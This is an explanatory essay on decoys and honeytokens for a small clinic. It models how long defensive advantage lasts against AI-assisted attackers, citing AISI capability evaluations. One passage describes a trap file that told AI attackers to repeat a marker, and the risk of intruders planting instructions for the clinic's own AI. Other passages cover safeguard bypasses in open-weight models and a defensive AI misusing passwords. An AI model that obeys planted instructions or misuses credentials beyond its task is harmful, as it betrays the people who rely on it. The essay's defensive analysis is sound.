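### Decoys that nobody looks after

Many owners don't keep their decoys up to date. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the internet-wide survey that identified 7,605 decoys from a single packet each also found that 27% had not been updated in the previous 31 months. Developers often fix the signs that give a decoy away, but the fixes only help if owners install them. The 27% figure may overstate the problem for decoys in general, because the survey could count only the decoys it recognised, and some decoys on the open internet may be old research projects that no organisation relies on.

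Neglect inside a network is harder to notice. A fake password whose alarm has stopped working looks like one that no intruder has tried. Suppose each alarm has a 3% chance of breaking in any month, perhaps because somebody changed the monitoring software. After 31 months without a test, 39% would still work. If the technician tested and repaired the alarms every month, at least 97% would usually be working.

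Decoys can also become easy to spot if the clinic changes its real systems but doesn't update the decoys. If it renames its servers, for example, decoys with the old style of name stand out. But TechRadar's *The evolution of cyber deception* warns that a decoy that copies the real systems too closely can reveal how its owner names and arranges them.

### Insiders and written records

*6 Ideas for a Protean Information Security Architecture* uses the Greek myth of Proteus as a warning about defences that rely on constant change. Menelaus captured the shape-shifting god after Proteus's own daughter told him how. An outsider would need days to discover what an employee may already know, or what an intruder can learn in a minute from that employee's email.

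The clinic could keep its list of decoys in the technician's head. But if the technician left, a successor might delete the decoys or save real patient data on one. Telling more people avoids that but makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows the list has an independent 2% chance of leaking it each year, the yearly chance of a leak is about 10% with five people and 33% with twenty. A sealed paper copy in the director's safe would probably be the best compromise, since an intruder on the network can't read it. When someone who knows the list leaves, the technician can replace the honeytokens fairly quickly, but moving or rebuilding fake servers takes longer.

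Decoys also have to fool dishonest employees without confusing honest ones. The researcher Fred Cohen told Communications of the ACM that if a fake is good enough to convince insiders, they will also come across it by accident and believe it. Salvatore Stolfo, who works on decoy files, agreed that deception is much harder to use against insiders, but said defenders can place fakes where legitimate users rarely touch them.

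If invented patients reached a clinic's live appointment system, a nurse might waste a morning phoning them, and a manager might count them in a report to the health authorities. Software can also mistake fakes for the real thing, as the legitimate AI agent did when it used a planted key and lost its access. The technician therefore has to keep the fakes out of every system that staff use for care, even though bait would be most convincing there.

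### Rules, blame and random decisions

Institutions often have good reasons to be predictable. Auditors compare the machines on a network with a list, suppliers may support equipment only in a fixed configuration, and staff need to know where a system is when it fails. Fixed procedures can also be a defence. If the clinic always phones a supplier on a known number before changing the supplier's bank details, even a convincing forged email won't work.

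Decoys also bring legal duties. Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, from a US government catalogue of security measures, calls for isolating decoys so that any malicious code they catch can't infect real systems. It adds that an organisation may need to consult its lawyers before using them.

Random decisions are hard to defend after something goes wrong. On one night in four the technician will be watching billing, and if an intruder takes the patient records that night, the director will want to know why nobody was guarding the clinic's most valuable server. The technician could correctly answer that they chose by tossing coins, but not many employees would like to give that answer. The director should approve the probabilities in writing beforehand, so that the clinic is responsible for the decision rather than the technician.

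An auditor who doesn't know the rota in advance can still check that the technician followed the agreed method. At the start of each month, the technician puts a new long random seed through a one-way function and gives the auditor the result, which doesn't let the auditor work out the seed. The auditor replies with a random number, and the rota program uses the seed and that number to make each night's choice. At the end of the month, the technician reveals the seed, and the auditor confirms that it matches the earlier result and reproduces every choice. The auditor's number stops the technician from trying many seeds and keeping the one with the most convenient rota.

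### Handing the work to AI

AI could relieve the shortage of attention that Zeltser describes. Roh and colleagues' agents planned decoys for a web application in minutes, for about $2. A similar agent could test every alarm each night, rename the decoys to match when the clinic renames its servers, and replace the honeytokens when a staff member leaves. Zeltser notes that the consultancy Gartner already recommends deception and moving target defence that work without waiting for a person. For a clinic with one technician, automation may be the only realistic way to maintain decoys.

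But the AI shouldn't make the random choices itself. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* cites research in which language models favoured some moves in rock-paper-scissors, even though they correctly stated that each move should be equally likely. They also favour certain digits when asked for a random number. The clinic's agent should get its random numbers from the operating system. Its decoys may also be predictable. If thousands of clinics use the same model to invent fake patients, an attacker can use that model to generate a few hundred and look for what they have in common.

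An agent that reads what intruders leave behind can also be misled by it. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told Mascellino that her team had set a trap, a file instructing any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven attacker they tracked repeated the marker, while a human attacker recognised the bait and ignored it. Morin sees this as an advantage for defenders, but an intruder could just as easily use the same trick, leaving instructions in a file or a login name for the clinic's own AI to read. Some models are more careful, such as the agents that recognised Pasquini and colleagues' planted message as manipulation.

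The clinic would also depend on its AI supplier. An outage, a price rise or an update that changes the model's behaviour could weaken the defence without anyone at the clinic noticing, especially if the technician no longer knows how it works. The clinic would still be responsible if the AI disconnected a doctor during an appointment.

The greatest risk is probably that an intruder takes control of the AI that plants and maintains all the decoys. That AI has to hold the full list of them, so the intruder would learn which machines are real and could switch off the alarms. The technician can limit the damage by planting a few extra honeytokens that aren't on the AI's list and sending their alarms straight to a phone. These would also reveal if the AI itself started using passwords it had no reason to touch.

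## How long an advantage would last

Even if the clinic maintains its decoys and random secrets perfectly, they will protect it less as attackers gain computing power. Suppose a defence multiplies the cost of an attack by m, and the amount of attacking an intruder can afford grows by a factor of g each year. After T years the intruder can afford gᵀ times as much as at the start, so it has made up for the defence when gᵀ = m. The advantage therefore lasts

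T = ln m / ln g.

Attackers don't publish their budgets, so g has to be estimated indirectly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If g is 4.6, a defence that doubles the cost of an attack loses its advantage after about five months. The advantage lasts about two years if the cost rises 23-fold, as in Tracebit's test, and about seven years if the defence uses a secret with 16 bits of entropy, which multiplies the work by 65,536.

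Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold growth to slow. But an attacker with a fixed budget also gains when prices fall, and Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

| g | What has changed at this rate | Factor of 2 lasts | Factor of 23 lasts | 16 bits last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 3.4 years | 12 years |
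| 4.6 | Capacity to run AI agents | 5 months | 2.1 years | 7.3 years |
| 9 | Price of AI performance, slowest fall | 4 months | 1.4 years | 5 years |
| 900 | Price of AI performance, fastest fall | 5 weeks | 5.5 months | 1.6 years |

### What the formula assumes

T is the time until the advantage disappears, which isn't the same as the time until a break-in. If an intruder can already afford k times the undefended cost of an attack, the defence keeps it out for only

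ln(m/k) / ln g

years, and not at all if k is at least m. Suppose a break-in costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and the intruder is willing to spend $1,680 on the clinic. Raising the cost 23-fold, to $3,864, would keep the intruder out for six and a half months instead of two years. Doubling the cost would never keep it out. The 16-bit memory layout that Shacham and colleagues attacked multiplied the work by tens of thousands, but each guess was so cheap that the attack still took under four minutes.

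More computing power helps an attacker only if it speeds up the work that the defence has multiplied. If the clinic's server accepts ten guesses a minute in total, an attacker with 4.6 times as many agents still gets ten guesses a minute. For that step g is 1, so ln g is zero and the advantage lasts indefinitely. An attacker that can copy an encrypted file and guess the key on its own machines faces no such limit.

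The formula also leaves out any improvements the defender makes. If the defender multiplies the cost of an attack by a further h each year, the advantage lasts ln m / (ln g − ln h) years, or indefinitely if h is at least g. Keeping up with 4.6-fold growth takes about 2.2 extra bits of entropy a year, which is easy where the clinic can use a longer key. It would be much harder to make decoys waste 4.6 times as much of an attacker's money each year as they did the year before.

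### Leaks and shortcuts

A defence multiplies the work only for an attacker that has to do the work. If somebody leaks the list of decoys, or an AI finds a flaw that reveals a program's memory layout, m falls to about 1 at once, however large it was. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year of a leak or shortcut that the clinic can't undo. (The figure is invented.) The average duration is then much shorter for the strongest defences:

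| Defence | Lasts if nothing leaks | Average with a 30% yearly chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 5 months | 5 months |
| Factor of 23 | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 bits | 7.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 40 bits | 18 years | 2.8 years |

Going from 16 to 40 bits adds 11 years if nothing leaks, but less than three months on average if leaks are this common. Reducing the chance of a leak to 10% a year would help far more, raising the average for 16 bits to about five years.

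If the records server's current address leaks, the clinic regains its advantage when the address next changes. But if a method leaks, such as how to recognize a standard decoy, attackers can share it in minutes and keep using it for years where owners don't install updates.

### How quickly attackers improve

AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* gives a separate estimate from Lyptus Research,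 a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024.

AISI's figure relies on few long tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models completed nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure the limits of those models' abilities. Task length is also different from a budget, so these doubling times shouldn't be used directly in the formula. They do suggest how long a simple delay might remain useful. If a defence turned a 20-hour job into a 40-hour one, the attacker would need one doubling to catch up, which recently took about five months.

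AISI's tests on whole simulated networks show the same rapid progress. Cooling Tower, in the table below, simulates an industrial control system.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but not Cooling Tower |
| May | A later version of Mythos Preview | Finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
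| May | GPT-5.5 | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| July | GLM-5.2, free to download | Got about as far in The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, from November 2025 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Took over Zero Energy in every completed run |

The formula assumes smooth growth, but attackers improve in jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen tests and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. A defender who expected a five-month advantage could have lost it the day such a model came out. The step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median cost of taking over the Zero Energy network by a factor of 2.6 and the median time by 2.8, enough to cancel the effect of any defence that had only doubled them. Constantin reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Both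 models took it over the first time AISI tested them.

An attacker can also improve without a new model. In the Lyptus tests, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's token limit from two million to ten million lengthened its time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. An attacker who used five times as many tokens could therefore overcome some delays immediately.

### When everyone gets the same abilities

Most criminals get a new AI ability some time after the leading laboratories do. The strongest models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer, which can monitor and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through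 most of 2025.

Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with earlier closed models, and Lyptus put the gap at 5.7 months. According to Epoch AI, the lag in general ability has averaged only four months since January. But not every open-weight developer keeps up. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a UK and US study, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

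AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 showed a similarly strong ability to build complete exploits about five months after Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which develops GLM-5.3, but a US government assessment also rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. If a lag of four to seven months holds again, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027.

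For the clinic, the lag makes a defence last longer. If a set of decoys stops working against the best closed models after five months, it may still work for another four to seven months against criminals who rely on open-weight ones. A defender who tests the decoys on the best closed models has that extra time to replace them. But some attackers don't wait for open-weight models to catch up, and Martin reports that they also buy access to models from illegal resellers.

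An attacker can also end an advantage early by switching to a cheaper open-weight model. AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28 on tasks that both solved every time. The saving may not carry over to a whole intrusion, because DeepSeek did much worse than Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, which simulates one.

### Whether investment eventually favours defenders

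Attackers and defenders both gain from better AI, so faster progress might not favour attackers for ever. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides put more effort into finding software flaws. In their model, a system has N flaws, and the attacker and defender put in enough effort to find A and D of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the two sides search independently, the expected number is

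min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each side finds 10, the attacker will have about nine that the defender missed. That number rises to about 25 if each finds 50, then falls to about nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. More effort therefore helps the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a large enough defending army can cover every gap in a border.

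The example assumes equal effort, but the clinic's side may improve more slowly. Suppose each side starts with enough effort to find one flaw in 100, and the attacker's effort grows 4.6-fold a year. The table shows how many usable flaws the attacker has if the defender's effort grows equally fast, and if it only doubles each year.

| Year | Defender grows 4.6-fold | Defender doubles |
|---|---|---|
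| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 17 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 90 |
| 4 | 0 | 84 |
| 5 | 0 | 68 |
| 6 | 0 | 36 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

The slower defender still wins eventually, but only after several years in which the attacker can use most of the flaws. Unpredictability might help it through those years. But to offset the attacker's growth from year 3 to year 7, a defence would have to multiply the resources an attack requires by 4.6⁴, or about 450, far more than any decoy achieved in these tests.

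The slow defender also wins only because the model assumes a fixed number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that better tools would decisively favour defenders if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appeared. A clinic that keeps adding software may never reach that point.

Similar AI tools could help defenders by leading both sides to the same flaws, but they would mainly help defenders who keep pace with the attacker. If both sides found flaws in exactly the same order, the attacker would have only A − D usable flaws. In year 2, that would cut the number from 17 to zero for the defender that keeps pace, but only from 20 to 17 for the slower one.

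The defender in this model is everyone who wants the flaws fixed, including software companies and volunteers, so the clinic doesn't have to look for flaws in Windows. But it does have to install the fixes, and no supplier will find a badly configured router on the clinic's own network. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a 2025 paper on organisations that lag behind in security, notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. The result also requires the defender to cover every way in. That may be possible for software flaws, but no patch will stop a clinic's receptionists from being tricked, and Garfinkel and Dafoe left such attacks for later work.

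### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux project patched over a thousand flaws in October 2026 alone and that large suppliers now fix hundreds in a single update. These figures suggest that developers are fixing flaws faster, but they don't show that developers have caught up with the rate at which flaws are found. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the number of newly reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

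A fix can also help attackers before it protects anyone. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before users receive them, and an attacker can study a change to find the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Even a clinic that installs every update immediately is exposed from when a fix is published until the update arrives.

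Most clinics take longer. If suppliers release λ fixes a month for the clinic's software, and each waits W months before the technician installs it, the number waiting at any time is on average

λ × W.

If 100 fixes are published each month and the clinic waits a month to install each one, attackers can read about 100 published fixes for flaws still open at the clinic. If AI doubles the number of fixes, the clinic will have 200 open flaws that anyone can look up, unless it halves the wait. Cutting the wait to 12 hours would leave fewer than four. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours and expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

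The increase in discovered flaws has so far caused less visible harm than it might have. In early November, officials said they had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. In Epoch AI's polls, the share of US adults affected by cyber incidents did not detectably increase between June and September. But the polls covered individuals rather than institutions, and ended before the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Those attacks used old flaws, so the clinic may be in more danger from its slowness to install existing fixes than from the newest discoveries.

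### What the extra time is worth

Delaying attackers is most useful if the clinic can finish a specific repair before the advantage runs out. If the repair takes H years, the defence has to multiply the attacker's costs by at least gᴴ. With g at 4.6:

| Repair | Time needed | Increase in attack cost needed |
|---|---|---|
| Install an urgent update | 1 week | 3% |
| Replace an old records system | 1 year | 4.6-fold |
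| Replace a scanner that no longer gets updates | 5 years | About 2,000-fold |

A decoy could plausibly last until the first two repairs were finished. The clinic would do better to disconnect the scanner from the rest of the network, because no realistic amount of deception would last until the replacement arrived.

Extra hours during an attack are valuable instead because they give the defender time to stop it. If decoys doubled the length of an overnight attack like the median Zero Energy run, the technician would have the whole next working day to notice the alarm and cut the intruder off. Without an alarm, or anyone to read it, the decoys would only delay the intruder's finish until late the next evening.

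If the clinic does nothing with two extra years, it will have the same weaknesses and face a stronger attacker. It may also have more patient records to lose. Automatic updates can install suppliers' latest fixes without any effort from the technician. They won't fix the clinic's own mistakes, such as shared passwords and forgotten accounts, so the technician should spend the time on those.
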